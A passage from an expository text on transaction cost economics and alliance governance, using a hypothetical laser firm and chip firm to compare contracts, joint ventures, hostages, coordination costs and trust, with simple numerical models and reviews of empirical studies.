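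Yet small stakes seem to restrain some very large firms. Japanese carmakers often own a few shares in suppliers that have invested heavily to serve them. Ahmadjian and Oxley, in *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry*, followed 138 listed suppliers between 1984 and 1996. When demand slumped from 1992 to 1995, the carmakers shifted orders from suppliers in which they held no shares to those in which they did. In ordinary times, however, the affiliated suppliers' sales rose and fell more with the carmakers' needs than other suppliers' did, and the carmakers seem to have compensated them with side payments and other help.

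The shares themselves were probably worth too little to explain this. Published directories in Japan show who owns shares in whom, and a carmaker that abandons an affiliated supplier damages its reputation. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006), in *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, argue that a hostage's strength depends on its value, its durability and how easily others can observe it. A small stake is a strong hostage in Japan because owners feel obliged to their affiliates and find it hard to sell their shares. Most of the restraint comes from *H* in the condition above, and a firm can't count on the same effect in a country without those customs. Other companies also can't see when a carmaker uses a secret, although they can see when it drops a supplier.

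A seat on the board can even make leakage worse. A director appointed by the chip firm will see budgets, technical plans and reports of failed experiments. The seat raises *q*, because she can watch the laser firm's conduct in the venture, but it also raises *g*, because she has more knowledge to take back to the chip firm. Kogut advises firms to assume from the start that their technology will leak, to count it as part of their capital contribution if they can price it, and not to share it if it is priceless.

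### Commitments without a company

Partners can give each other hostages without owning anything together. Each could deposit a cash bond with a neutral agent, an arrangement called escrow, and agree that if one cheats, its bond goes to charity. The other partner then gains nothing by inventing a breach, but also gets no compensation for a real one. The agent can also hold designs or software code, and release them if the firm that supplied them stops cooperating. Someone still has to decide whether a breach occurred, and a leak is as hard to prove to an escrow agent as to a judge.

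A cross-licence can be a stronger hostage than a stake in a joint venture. If the chip firm needs the laser firm's patents for half its products and would lose the licence by cheating, it may have far more to lose than its share of a venture. The laser firm can also end the licence without dissolving a profitable company, although it may lose the chip firm's patents in return.

Purchases can also act as a hostage. Ahmadjian and Oxley found that when Japanese carmakers held no shares in their suppliers, they bought more from the suppliers that committed more capacity to them. They consider this a weaker hostage than equity, but often sufficient when the hazards are moderate. Partners can also use a contract to get some of the oversight that a joint board provides. Hennart and Silverman cite a study by Jeffrey Reuer and Shivaram Devarakonda, who found that some contractual alliances rely so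 heavily on administrative committees that they may be more hierarchical than equity joint ventures.

Franchising shows how hostages can work among many independent firms. A traveller who eats badly at one branch blames the whole chain, so a branch can save money by cutting quality while the others share the harm. The economist Benjamin Klein described franchisers that make their franchisees rent the land under their outlets on short leases. A franchisee that cuts quality can then lose both the lease and much of what it invested in the site. Williamson argues that franchisees would want such a penalty even if no franchiser imposed it, because each suffers when another cheats. Unlike an equity share, this penalty doesn't shrink as more firms join. In the example above, a $30 million bond from each partner would still be large enough to deter cheating with ten research partners.

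## Matching the structure to the project: asset specificity and uncertainty

A bond, a joint board and a jointly owned company all cost money, and a small project may not justify any of them. Williamson proposed that firms choose the form of governance that handles each transaction at the lowest cost, a hypothesis he called discriminating alignment. The hypothesis explains little on its own, since almost any choice might be the cheapest for some reason. To make predictions, he had to specify how the forms differ and which features of a project make one form cheaper than another.

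### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

In his 1991 article *Comparative Economic Organization*, Williamson compares markets, hybrids and hierarchies (single firms with a chain of command).

An independent laser maker that cuts its costs keeps the savings. A division of a larger firm that reimbursed its costs would gain little from cutting them, but a boss could order it to. Courts will enforce a contract between two firms but will generally stay out of a dispute between two divisions of one firm, so Williamson calls the firm its own court of ultimate appeal. Partners in a hybrid fall in between. They treat their contract as a rough framework, depart from it when both see a reason to, and go to court only as a last resort.

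| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one's own results | strong | medium | weak |
| Administrative control | weak | medium | strong |
| Ability to adapt separately | strong | medium | weak |
| Ability to adapt together | weak | medium | strong |
| Reliance on contract law and courts | strong | medium | weak |

Williamson counted joint ventures among the hybrids, so both options open to our laser and chip firms belong in the middle column. The joint venture is closer to hierarchy because its general manager can give orders, but its two owners remain separate firms that can sue each other. Because of such mixtures, Makadok and Coff object in *Both Market and Hierarchy* to theories that place every hybrid on a single scale from market to hierarchy.

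Williamson considered asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value if the relationship ends, the most important feature of a project. Suppose the laser firm spends $3 million on a test bench built around the chip firm's circuits, and could sell it elsewhere for $500,000. The other $2.5 million depends on the chip firm. Skills can be specific too, as when the laser engineers spend two years learning the chip firm's design software. A firm that could choose among ten partners at the start may by then have only one realistic partner, a change that Williamson calls the fundamental transformation. The firms can limit it by designing the switch around standard parts, though the switch may then perform worse.

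Williamson draws the cost of each form as a curve that rises with asset specificity, *k*. Write *M(k)* for the market, *X(k)* for the hybrid and *H(k)* for the hierarchy. When nothing is specific, the market is cheapest and the hierarchy most expensive, because of its bureaucracy:

*M(0) < X(0) < H(0)*.

The market is the cheapest structure when asset specificity is low, but its costs rise fastest as specificity increases, while the hierarchy's rise slowest. The hybrid is therefore cheapest over some middle range, and the hierarchy beyond that.

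Frequent disturbances narrow the middle range. A trader can respond to a new price without asking anyone, and a boss can order two departments to change course, but partners in a hybrid have to agree first. As Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar (2006) explain in *Make, buy, or ally*, reaching agreement takes time, and the next disturbance may arrive before the partners have settled the last one. Williamson predicted that hybrids would therefore become less viable and that firms would turn to the market or to hierarchy instead.

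A joint venture only partly avoids this problem. Its manager can change a supplier without asking the parents, but usually needs the consent of both for a new budget or a different product. If the switch project were likely to need a new direction every few months, Williamson's argument would support a merger, or no alliance at all, at least as strongly as a joint venture.

### A threshold with numbers

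Sampson's diagram of the choice between a contract and a joint venture becomes a simple model if both costs are straight lines. Let *h* measure the hazard of the project, and let

*cost of a contract = ah*

*cost of a joint venture = B + bh*,

where *a* is greater than *b*. Each unit of hazard costs *a* under a contract and *b* in a joint venture, and *B* is the fixed cost of setting up and running the company. The two costs are equal at

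*h\* = B / (a − b)*.

Suppose *B* is $10 million, *a* is $4 million and *b* is $1.5 million. Then the threshold *h\** is 4, and at that hazard either form costs $16 million. At a hazard of 2, the contract costs $8 million and the joint venture $13 million. At a hazard of 6, the contract costs $24 million and the joint venture $19 million. Choosing the wrong form costs an extra $2.5 million for each unit between the hazard and the threshold. Sampson has looked for this kind of loss in real alliances.

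The threshold moves as follows when *a* stays at $4 million:

| *B* ($ million) | *b* ($ million) | *h\** |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 20 |

Doubling the fixed cost doubles the threshold. The effect of *b* grows as it approaches *a*. Raising *b* from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the threshold by about one unit, but raising it from 3 to 3.5 raises the threshold by ten, and once *b* reaches *a* no hazard is great enough to justify the company. This matters for leakage, which happens largely out of the joint board's sight. If the company stops few leaks, *b* will be close to *a*, and lower legal fees won't be enough to justify the company.

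*b* also includes any extra quarrels that a hazardous project brings to the board, which Sampson's diagram leaves out.

How often the partners deal with each other matters too. If one company can run five projects of equal hazard, its fixed cost per project falls to $2 million and the threshold falls to 0.8. Williamson made this argument about frequency, but researchers have rarely tested it, and Geyskens and colleagues left it out of their analysis because there were too few studies.

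The comparison so far is between a joint venture and a fairly bare contract. Suppose the firms could instead add a committee, an outside auditor and a bond to the contract, at a fixed cost of $3 million, and that each unit of hazard would then cost $2.5 million. The bare contract would be cheapest up to a hazard of 2, the stronger contract from 2 to 7, and the joint venture only above 7. For a project with a hazard of 5, the joint venture would cost less than the bare contract, but the stronger contract would cost less than either.

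### Three kinds of uncertainty

The firms developing the optical switch may face several kinds of uncertainty. Under market or volume uncertainty, they don't know how many switches telephone companies will order. Under technological uncertainty, they don't know whether another technology will replace their kind of laser. Under behavioural uncertainty, the laser firm can't tell whether the chip firm is keeping its promises.

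Different kinds of uncertainty can call for different structures. Geyskens and colleagues expected volume uncertainty to favour hierarchy, because a firm can adjust its own production more easily than it can renegotiate with a supplier. They expected behavioural uncertainty to favour hierarchy too, because a firm can inspect its own staff. But they expected technological uncertainty to favour the market, where a firm can drop a partner whose technology has become obsolete.

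Crook, Combs and colleagues (2013), in *Organizing Around Transaction Costs*, derived the opposite prediction about technology from the same theory. They reasoned that a firm can't write a good contract for a technology whose future it can't foresee, so it should move towards hierarchy. Both arguments are plausible, which is a problem for the theory, because someone can claim either result on technological uncertainty as support.

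Williamson's own view of uncertainty also changed. According to a review of the theory by Cuypers, Hennart, Silverman and Ertug, he emphasised unpredictable conditions in 1973, a partner's unpredictable opportunism in 1981, and conditions again in 1991. He held that uncertain conditions matter little unless assets are specific, because a firm with nothing tied up in the relationship can leave. In the threshold model, this amounts to making *h* the product of specificity and uncertainty, so with no specific assets *h* is zero however turbulent the market. If specificity is 1, uncertainty has to reach 4 before a joint venture is worthwhile, and if specificity is 2, it has to reach only 2.

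Leakage doesn't fit this rule, because the laser firm can lose its know-how to a partner even if it has bought no special equipment and could leave at any time. Cuypers and colleagues report that studies of multinational firms and of innovation therefore treat behavioural uncertainty as a hazard in its own right. That approach seems better for a research alliance.

### What the reviews found

Williamson said in his Nobel lecture that more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics had been done by 2006 and that they broadly supported it. David and Han (2004) found more mixed support in *A systematic assessment of the empirical support for transaction cost economics*. The 308 statistical tests they examined, from 63 articles, supported the theory on asset specificity but gave relatively little support on uncertainty. David and Han also found considerable disagreement about how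 to measure the theory's main concepts.

Geyskens and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict with a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from different studies. They found strong support for the theory, both in firms' choices between making and buying and in their choices between an alliance and an ordinary purchase. They didn't find that asset specificity predicted these choices better than uncertainty did, although Williamson had called specificity the theory's "big locomotive".

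The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Counting significant results, as David and Han do, can understate a modest effect. If only four of ten small studies of a real effect reach statistical significance, the count makes the effect look unsupported, but the combined data may show it clearly. Grouping all kinds of uncertainty together can also hide effects that point in different directions. Geyskens and colleagues did not find a difference between specificity and uncertainty, but that doesn't show that the two matter equally.

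The larger meta-analysis by Crook and colleagues covers 143 studies and 101,937 observations. Most of Williamson's predictions about project features held, but volume uncertainty led firms to hybrids rather than hierarchy. Crook and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to keep an asset in-house if it was valuable and hard to copy as well as specific. They concluded that the theory works but leaves much of what firms do unexplained.

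In their review, Cuypers and colleagues consider it well established that unpredictable conditions push firms towards hierarchy when assets are specific. Studies of the effect of unpredictable conditions alone have given mixed results. Cuypers and colleagues judge that behavioural uncertainty has proved as relevant as asset specificity, especially outside the make-or-buy decisions that early studies concentrated on.

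Even the evidence on asset specificity is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Many researchers measured it by how much a firm spends on research or marketing, assuming that such spending creates specialised assets. Others have used the same figures to measure how easily a firm can take its skills into new industries, which is nearly the opposite. Some researchers surveyed firms about how much they had invested in a relationship, but not about what the investment would be worth elsewhere. By that measure, the laser firm's $3 million test bench would count the same even if the firm could resell it for $2.9 million.

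Cuypers and colleagues add that most studies measured only one side's investments, though both sides have to agree to the structure. This is a serious gap for alliances, because the chip firm may refuse a joint venture that would suit the laser firm.

The meta-analyses also don't compare joint ventures with contracts. Crook and colleagues count both joint ventures and other alliances as hybrids, while Geyskens and colleagues include in hierarchy some contracts that give one party authority over the other. Their results support using something more than an ordinary purchase when the hazards are high. To decide whether that should be a joint venture, the laser firm has to go back to narrower studies such as Oxley's and Sampson's.

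### Whose costs, and what about the gains?

Zajac and Olsen (1993), in *From Transaction Cost to Transactional Value Analysis*, argue that Williamson's reasoning suits a single firm deciding whether to buy its supplier, but not two firms deciding whether to cooperate. A firm buying its supplier needs to consider only its own costs. In a joint venture, it is unclear whose costs the partners should minimise, and they also care about what they can gain together.

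Bargaining can, in principle, settle whose costs count. Consider a project with a hazard of 5, which costs the two firms $20 million under a contract and $17.5 million in a joint venture. Suppose the laser firm bears $16 million of the contract's cost and $9 million of the venture's, while the chip firm bears $4 million and $8.5 million. The venture saves the laser firm $7 million but costs the chip firm an extra $4.5 million. If the laser firm gives the chip firm a payment or a larger share of the profits worth between $4.5 million and $7 million, both will be better off. But neither firm knows the other's costs, and each has reason to exaggerate its own, so they may fail to agree on a venture that would benefit both.

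The objection about gains is harder to answer. Zajac and Olsen imagine two firms racing many competitors to launch a product. One way of cooperating requires a large committed investment but gets the product to market much sooner. The partners may sensibly choose it even if a looser arrangement would have lower transaction costs. Firms that want to learn from each other may likewise accept a closer, riskier arrangement because they'll learn more.

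Williamson had already conceded that he gave transaction costs "inordinate weight" to correct earlier neglect. A defender could say that the theory holds the gains constant to isolate the costs. Zajac and Olsen reply that holding the gains constant won't work if the arrangements that create the most value also tend to have the highest transaction costs.

The threshold model can accommodate them. If the joint venture creates extra value *v*, the threshold becomes

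*h\* = (B − v) / (a − b)*.

With the original figures, an extra $6 million of value lowers the threshold from 4 to 1.6, and an extra $10 million makes the joint venture worthwhile even with no hazard. If the board's slow decisions delay the switch and cost $5 million in sales, *v* is negative and the threshold rises to 6.

However, a researcher who uses *v* to explain real firms' choices has to measure it. Otherwise they can explain any surprising joint venture by supposing that it created extra value, much as people once invoked transaction costs to explain everything. Zajac and Olsen's race to market is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that only evidence can settle whether costs or gains matter more.

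### Keeping the commitment small

The real-options view gives firms a reason to avoid large commitments when the future is uncertain. A real option is a chance to invest later without an obligation to do so. If the laser firm doesn't know whether the switch will sell, it can begin with a small project and expand if demand looks promising. It has to weigh the risk that a rival gets ahead while it waits against the risk of building a company for a product nobody wants.

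Crook and colleagues' finding on volume uncertainty fits the real-options view, because a hybrid lets a firm enter an uncertain market without paying for everything itself. But they counted joint ventures as hybrids. A joint venture is a smaller commitment than a merger and a larger one than a contract, so under the real-options view it can be a good choice for a firm considering a merger but a poor one for a firm that could manage with a contract. An option to buy out the partner later can also make a venture more flexible.

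Suppose the firms don't know whether the hazard of their project is 1 or 8, and think both equally likely. The average is 4.5, just above the original threshold of 4. On average, a contract would cost $18 million and a joint venture $16.75 million, so the joint venture is the better choice under the simple model.

Now suppose they can start under a contract and will learn the true hazard once it has done a fifth of the damage it can do under that contract. If the hazard is 1, they keep the contract and pay $4 million in total. If it is 8, they form the company at that point and pay $26 million in total. The average is $15 million, less than the cost of choosing either form at the start and keeping it.

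Waiting is worthwhile here only because little goes wrong in the meantime. If half the damage happens before the firms learn the true hazard, the average cost of waiting rises to $18 million, and they would do better to form the company at once. This is quite likely with leakage, since the engineers may explain the most valuable things in the first few months, and ending the contract won't undo that.

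The laser firm can still keep its options open if the two firms start by agreeing how the laser and the chip will connect, which reveals little about how either is made. They can then decide whether to form a company before anyone explains how to grow the crystals.

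## Coordination costs: the rival explanation for joint ventures

A fixed connection between the laser and the chip would protect the laser firm's secrets and save both firms many meetings, because each could redesign its own part freely as long as the connection stayed the same. Without it, a change by one firm can undo a month of the other's work, even if both are honest. The firms might then want a board, a manager with authority and a set of procedures just to coordinate the work. If so, forming a joint venture wouldn't show that they feared each other.

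Gulati and colleagues distinguish failures of coordination from failures of cooperation. Two willing partners can each assume that the other has ordered the test equipment, or build parts that don't fit together. Gulati and colleagues attribute much of the problem to limited attention, because people who divide a project into tasks tend to overlook how the tasks affect each other. Differences in how firms work can also make coordination harder. A start-up that makes decisions informally may wait weeks for a large partner whose decisions go through three committees. A joint venture's own staff, manager and procedures can help with these problems.

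### How tasks depend on each other

In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence between tasks. The easiest to manage is pooled interdependence, where each task adds to a common result but nobody needs anyone else's output to continue. The laser firm and the chip firm might each test a different batch of lasers for a year and put the failure rates into one database. They need only a few common rules, such as the test temperature and what counts as a failure. (A pooling contract is something else, and partners who sign one often depend on each other much more closely.)

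Under sequential interdependence, one task depends on the output of another. If the chip firm can't design its driver chip until the laser firm has finished the laser, the firms need a schedule, and a delay in the laser will delay the chip.

Under reciprocal interdependence, each of two tasks needs the other's output. Current from the chip heats the laser, which changes the laser's light. The laser firm then alters the mounting, which changes the load on the chip. The engineers can't settle this in a schedule beforehand, so they have to keep adjusting to each other.

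A little arithmetic shows how quickly the adjustments can multiply. Suppose that every change by one firm has a chance *p* of forcing a change by the other. One initial change then leads on average to

*1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)*

changes in total. If *p* is 0.5, that makes two changes, with one handover between the firms. If *p* is 0.9, it makes ten changes and nine handovers. At three weeks for each handover, because someone has to arrange a meeting and get approval from both firms, the nine would take 27 weeks. A manager who could settle each one in two working days would need less than four. She would be well worth her salary in the second project and probably not in the first, though nobody cheats in either.

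### Both motives at once

Gulati and Singh (1998), in *The architecture of cooperation*, tested whether coordination costs affect the form of an alliance. They used alliance announcements from three worldwide industries over 20 years and ranked joint ventures as having the most hierarchical controls, followed by alliances with a minority stake and then purely contractual alliances. They traced coordination costs to the interdependence of tasks across firms and the complexity of the ongoing work, and treated concerns about appropriation as a separate influence. They concluded that both anticipated coordination costs and appropriation concerns influenced how much hierarchical control firms adopted.

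The ranking fits the second influence better than the first. A minority stake gives the chip firm a reason to care about the laser firm's profits, but it doesn't give anyone authority over the switch. A contract with a full-time project manager might coordinate the work better, although it would rank lower. Announcements are also indirect evidence of either motive. They describe what firms plan to do together, so a researcher has to judge from the plans how closely the tasks will depend on each other, and firms rarely say in them that they distrust a new partner.

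The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the same projects tend to raise both problems. A project with many technologies brings more engineers into contact, so more can leak, and it also creates more tasks that have to fit together. Gulati and colleagues make this point about research-intensive alliances. These are often joint ventures, perhaps because the partners find each other's work hard to monitor, or perhaps because they expect their tasks to affect each other unpredictably. Oxley's finding that alliances with more partners and more technologies were more hierarchical fits either explanation.

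The remedies overlap too. A common computer system for the two firms' designs helps their engineers coordinate, and it is also a hostage, since neither firm could use it with anyone else. But some protections make coordination worse. Harsh penalties for leaks can discourage engineers from mentioning a failed experiment, even when hearing about it would save their partner three months. Gulati and Singh assumed that the two problems arise independently and add up, and Gulati and colleagues later described that assumption as a significant limitation.

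### A test among very different partners

Sampson's study of 232 telecommunications alliances offers one way to separate the explanations. Joint ventures were less common among partners whose technologies differed so much that they had trouble communicating but also had little chance to steal from each other.

One reason to expect the opposite is the theory that firms exist because they are good at sharing knowledge. Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander argue that people inside a firm have a common language and routines, which would make know-how easier to pass on even if nobody cheated. Conner and Prahalad add that a manager's knowledge can partly replace an employee's. For example, an employee will change the solder because the manager says so, without first needing the explanation an independent contractor would want.

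Sampson took all the domestic research alliances that firms in the industry formed between 1991 and 1993. She left out international ones because a firm might join those mainly to enter a regulated foreign market. To measure how different two partners were, she counted each firm's patents in every class of the American patent system and calculated

*D = 1 − (F₁ · F₂) / (|F₁| |F₂|)*,

where *F₁* and *F₂* are the two lists of patent counts. *D* is 0 if the partners spread their patents across classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no class in common. If the laser firm has 30 laser patents and 10 chip patents, and the chip firm has the reverse, *D* is 0.4. With 30 and 2 it would be about 0.87. The total number of patents makes no difference, so a small firm can be technologically identical to a giant.

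She then estimated the chance of a joint venture with a probit, a statistical model for outcomes with two possibilities. For two partners whose research goes beyond customising an existing product, but who neither seek next-generation technology nor manufacture or market together, her basic estimates imply the following:

| Difference between partners (*D*) | Chance of a joint venture |
|---|---|
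| 0.70 | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 7% |
| 0.88 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 1.4% |

The leakage explanation predicts the fall above 0.88, but the evidence for that fall comes from very few cases. Only 15 of the 232 alliances were joint ventures. *D* was exactly 1 in 174 of the 232 alliances, so most of the sample is at one end of the curve. The two estimates that give the curve its shape are each only about twice their standard error. The simple correlation between *D* and the choice of a joint venture is 0.001, so the result depends entirely on the curve's bend.

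Even partners with a *D* of 1 may be able to learn from each other. Patent classes are narrow, so two makers of telephone equipment may patent in different classes even though their engineers understand each other well. Sampson considered grouping related classes, which would have spread the firms out more, but any grouping would be somewhat arbitrary.

Even if the curve is right, it is stronger evidence against the knowledge-sharing theory than against the coordination explanation in general. Firms with nothing in common may have a lot to teach each other but no need to do so. If the laser firm and the chip firm agree on a standard connection, the chip designers don't need to know how the laser works inside. The two firms' tasks then hardly depend on each other, so a contract is enough, whether or not anyone fears a leak.

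Sampson's other estimates give some support to the coordination explanation. Among partners with no patent class in common, the chance of a joint venture rises from 1.4 percent to about 23 percent if they want to develop next-generation technology and also plan to manufacture, market or supply something together. If such partners really can't absorb each other's knowledge, fear of leakage can't easily explain this increase, but a need to coordinate can. The 23 percent is rough, because the model assumes that ambitious projects shift the underlying score by the same amount no matter how different the partners are.

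### Three or more firms

Adding partners makes an alliance harder to monitor, and the difficulty of coordinating it can grow even faster. Suppose a change by one firm has a 40 percent chance of forcing a change by each of the others. With two firms, one change leads to an average of 1.7 changes in total, counting the first. With three, the average is five. With four, each change causes more than one new change on average, so the expected total has no limit. The firms would then have to redesign the product so that its parts affected each other less, or give someone the authority to stop the revisions.

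The number of changes also depends on which firms directly affect each other. If a third firm packages the chips and never affects the laser directly, the three firms form a line, and one initial change leads to between two and three changes in total instead of five.

Li, Eden and colleagues (2012), in *Governance in multilateral R&D alliances*, found a similar pattern in the use of equity. They studied 2,423 research alliances, 733 of which had more than two partners, and compared "chain" and "net" alliances among those with three. Judging by the names, each firm in a chain deals mainly with the next, while all the firms in a net deal with each other. Nets were more likely than chains to use equity, and the strength of this link depended on the alliance's scope.

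We would expect this if firms use equity to coordinate, but each firm in a net also exposes its knowledge to two partners instead of one. Li and colleagues themselves started from social exchange theory, which is about how people give help and expect help in return. They also found that multilateral alliances lasted longer when they had the structure the theory predicted. Lasting longer is an imperfect sign of success for a research alliance, since some end because the research is finished.

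If both problems grow with the number of partners, larger groups should be more likely to choose joint ventures, but two studies don't find this. Sampson found no significant effect of having more than two partners, and *Multi-party alliances*, a dissertation on why firms form such groups, finds that the groups still prefer the flexibility of contracts. It also finds that larger groups work together more easily in industries such as aircraft and computers, where products consist of many small parts that different firms can own. Perhaps most groups that form can divide the work cleanly and so don't need a joint venture. A joint venture also becomes harder to run with each new owner, particularly if every owner has a veto.

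Joint ventures with many owners seem to have more trouble. Garcia-Canal, Valdes and Ariño compared 87 joint ventures in *More than two are a crowd* and found that those with two partners were more effective than those with more. Close relations between the partners made a significant difference in the two-party ventures, while monitoring was crucial in the larger ones. This suggests that firms in a large group worry about what the others are doing even when they all own shares.

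Shared ownership doesn't guarantee that information flows, either. *Three's a Crowd?*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a study of 248 international joint ventures in China with three or more partners. Cliques were more likely to form when the partners' national backgrounds were unbalanced. They disrupted communication and distracted the partners from the venture's larger goals, and ventures with cliques were more likely to dissolve. Even with a joint board, two owners can settle matters beforehand and leave the third to find out at the meeting.

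### When a project office is enough

The two explanations lead to different advice. Sampson quotes the economist Nicolai Foss, who argues that without opportunism, it wouldn't matter who owned what, because people could meet under the same factory roof, bring or rent their own equipment, and work out good routines as a team. Sampson takes her results to suggest that firms may be able to develop good ways of communicating whatever the legal form of their alliance.

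The laser firm and the chip firm could set up a project office by contract. It might have one manager, a few engineers on loan from each side, a shared schedule, and a rule that neither firm changes the connection without warning the other. The contract could let the manager order any redesign that costs less than, say, $50,000. Closing the office would also be much simpler than dissolving a company.

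Suppose two projects would each lose $20 million under a bare contract. The first would lose $15 million to poor coordination and $5 million to leakage, and the second would lose $5 million to poor coordination and $15 million to leakage. An office costs $3 million and prevents four-fifths of the coordination losses but no leakage. A joint venture costs $8 million and prevents four-fifths of both kinds of loss.

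| Total cost ($ million) | Bare contract | Contract with office | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly coordination losses | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Mostly leakage losses | 20 | 19 | 12 |

Firms that consider only a bare contract and a joint venture will choose the joint venture for both projects, so a researcher who sees their choices can't tell which problem they had. If the firms also consider the office, they no longer need a joint venture for the first project. The example also makes a generous assumption about how much leakage a joint venture prevents, since the venture gives no view into the partners' own laboratories. If it prevented only a fifth of the leakage, it would cost $15 million in the first project and $21 million in the second, and the office would be the cheapest choice for both.

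Firms may miss the cheaper option partly because of who drafts the agreement. Gulati and colleagues note that outside lawyers often handle the clauses against cheating, many of which are standard text, while the firm's own managers usually have the knowledge needed to write good coordination clauses. A firm that leaves the structure to its lawyers could end up with a company that is well protected against cheating but has no workable schedule.

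An office can also create a new route for leaks, because its manager has to see both firms' unfinished designs to notice that they clash. A manager who belongs to neither firm may help. *Structural Strategies for Mitigating Transaction Costs In Multipartner Alliances* proposes that groups of firms will often choose at least one partner with a noncommercial orientation. A university that sells neither lasers nor chips could employ the manager, who would tell each firm only what it had to change.

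## Prior dealings and trust as a substitute for equity

Suppose the laser firm and the chip firm had already finished several projects together without a quarrel, instead of being strangers. The laser firm might then accept a contract where it would otherwise have wanted a joint venture, either because it has learned that the chip firm is reliable or because it believes the chip firm wants the next project too much to risk losing it.

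The difference matters when both firms know a project will be their last together. The chip firm then has no future business to lose, but whatever the laser firm has learned about the chip firm's character still holds.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the laser firm starts out thinking there is a chance *r* that its partner is reliable and would never cheat. An unreliable partner would cheat, and be found out, in a fraction *c* of projects. After *n* projects without an incident, the chance that the partner is reliable has risen to

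*r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − c)ⁿ)*.

If *r* is 70 percent and *c* is 30 percent, five clean projects raise the laser firm's confidence to 93 percent. If *c* is only 5 percent, because most cheating would go unnoticed, the same five projects raise it to 75 percent. The laser firm can therefore learn a lot about whether the chip firm meets deadlines and sends good engineers, since it would notice if the chip firm didn't, but much less about whether the chip firm leaks.

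The first few dealings may not build much trust. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, studied the suppliers of two large American carmakers and found that the firms were ambivalent early on and that trust didn't grow steadily with the length of the relationship.

### The value of the next project

The second reason applies even if the chip firm isn't honest. *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?* (Ryall and Sampson, 2006) recounts the economist Lester Telser's 1980 argument that even an agreement with gaps can enforce itself if both sides value their future dealings enough. Economists call this effect the shadow of the future.

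Let *π* be the chip firm's yearly profit from working with the laser firm, and *g* its one-time gain from cheating. Let *δ* be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the cooperation will have ended by then. The chip firm keeps faith if

*δπ / (1 − δ) ≥ g*.

The left side is the discounted value of all future cooperation. In the earlier condition for a joint venture, this value was part of *H*, the losses a cheating partner suffers beyond its share of the venture.

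Suppose the chip firm earns $8 million a year from the relationship and could gain $40 million by misusing the laser know-how. At 5 percent interest, the result depends heavily on how likely the relationship is to survive each year:

| Chance of continuing each year | Value of future cooperation | Enough to deter a $40 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $76 million | yes |
| 90% | $48 million | yes |
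| 80% | $26 million | no |
| 70% | $16 million | no |

At 90 percent, the two firms need no shared company to keep the chip firm honest. But the calculation assumes that the laser firm discovers a leak at once, when discovery often takes years. If the chip firm expects three more years of profitable cooperation before the laser firm notices, its loss is worth only about $30 million today, and cheating pays. The loss also shrinks if the chip firm can find another partner. If a different laser maker would bring it $5 million a year, it would lose only $3 million a year, or $18 million in total.

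Reputation can make up some of the difference. Gulati and colleagues point out that a firm known for cheating may lose other partners too, and that firms may prefer high-status partners because those partners have more reputation to lose. Reputation deters cheating only if other firms hear about the breach and believe it.

An approaching end date weakens the incentive. Suppose the cooperation is certain to last until a fixed date and then end. With six years left, the chip firm's $8 million a year is worth about $41 million, just enough to deter it from cheating. With five years left, it is worth about $35 million, and the chip firm would rather cheat. A laser firm that works this out will stop sharing its know-how at that point. But then the chip firm has nothing to lose by cheating a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the first, so in theory a known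 end date can prevent cooperation from ever starting.

Firms often cooperate under contracts with an end date. Ryall and Sampson examined 52 technology alliance contracts from telecommunications equipment and microelectronics. Most had fixed termination dates, and the average alliance was to last two years. But the relationship can continue after a contract ends, and partners that expect to sign another still have something to lose.

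### Two samples that disagree

In a 1995 study of alliances formed between 1970 and 1989 in several industries, Ranjay Gulati found that partners that had already formed more alliances together were less likely to use equity in the next one. Gulati took this as evidence that familiarity breeds trust, and that trust can replace some of the protection that shared ownership gives. Early studies had treated each alliance as if the partners had never met. Gulati argued that this approach made sense for a firm deciding whether to make or buy a part, but not for alliances, because the same two firms may form several over the years. In 1998, he and Singh also found that firms with earlier ties chose less hierarchical controls.

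Gulati also found that alliances between firms from the same country were less likely to involve equity than international ones. Firms may find it easier to trust a partner from their own country, whose reputation they know. But they can also sue that partner in their own courts, so this finding is weaker evidence for trust than the finding on repeated alliances.

The telecommunications evidence doesn't show the same effect of repeated dealing. In *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, Sampson studied 464 research alliances formed between 1991 and 1993, of which 65 were joint ventures. The correlation between the number of earlier alliances and the choice of a joint venture was 0.014, and it stayed close to zero when she controlled for the project's scope, the number of partners and the legal systems of their home countries. This agrees with Oxley's 1997 result on partners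 that had worked together before.

Sampson's result is less decisive than the correlation of 0.014 makes it look. About 14 percent of her alliances were joint ventures. Within her estimate's margin of error, one more earlier alliance could lower the chance of a joint venture from that level to about 9 percent or raise it to about 20 percent. No pair in the sample had more than four earlier alliances, and the typical pair had one. If trust takes longer than that to develop, as Gulati and Sytch's study of carmakers suggests, many of these partners may still have been in the ambivalent period.

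Sampson's smaller study of domestic alliances also found no significant effect, but it adds little independent evidence because its alliances come from the same industry, years and database.

The studies also differ slightly in what they compared. Gulati looked at whether an alliance involved equity at all, while Sampson compared joint ventures with pooling contracts. If familiar partners mostly drop minority stakes rather than joint ventures, Gulati would find an effect and Sampson wouldn't.

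### Does trust replace a contract or improve it?

Economists and sociologists also disagree about how trust affects contracts. If trust substitutes for formal safeguards, partners that trust each other should write looser contracts and save on legal fees, but if it complements those safeguards, they should write more careful ones.

The evidence for substitution comes from offshore drilling, where oil and gas companies hire the same drillers repeatedly. Under a fixed-price contract, a driller that finishes late bears the extra cost, so it has a strong reason to work fast. Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, found that companies were less likely to use fixed-price contracts with drillers they dealt with more often. A driller that wants to be hired again has a reason to work well even without a fixed-price contract.

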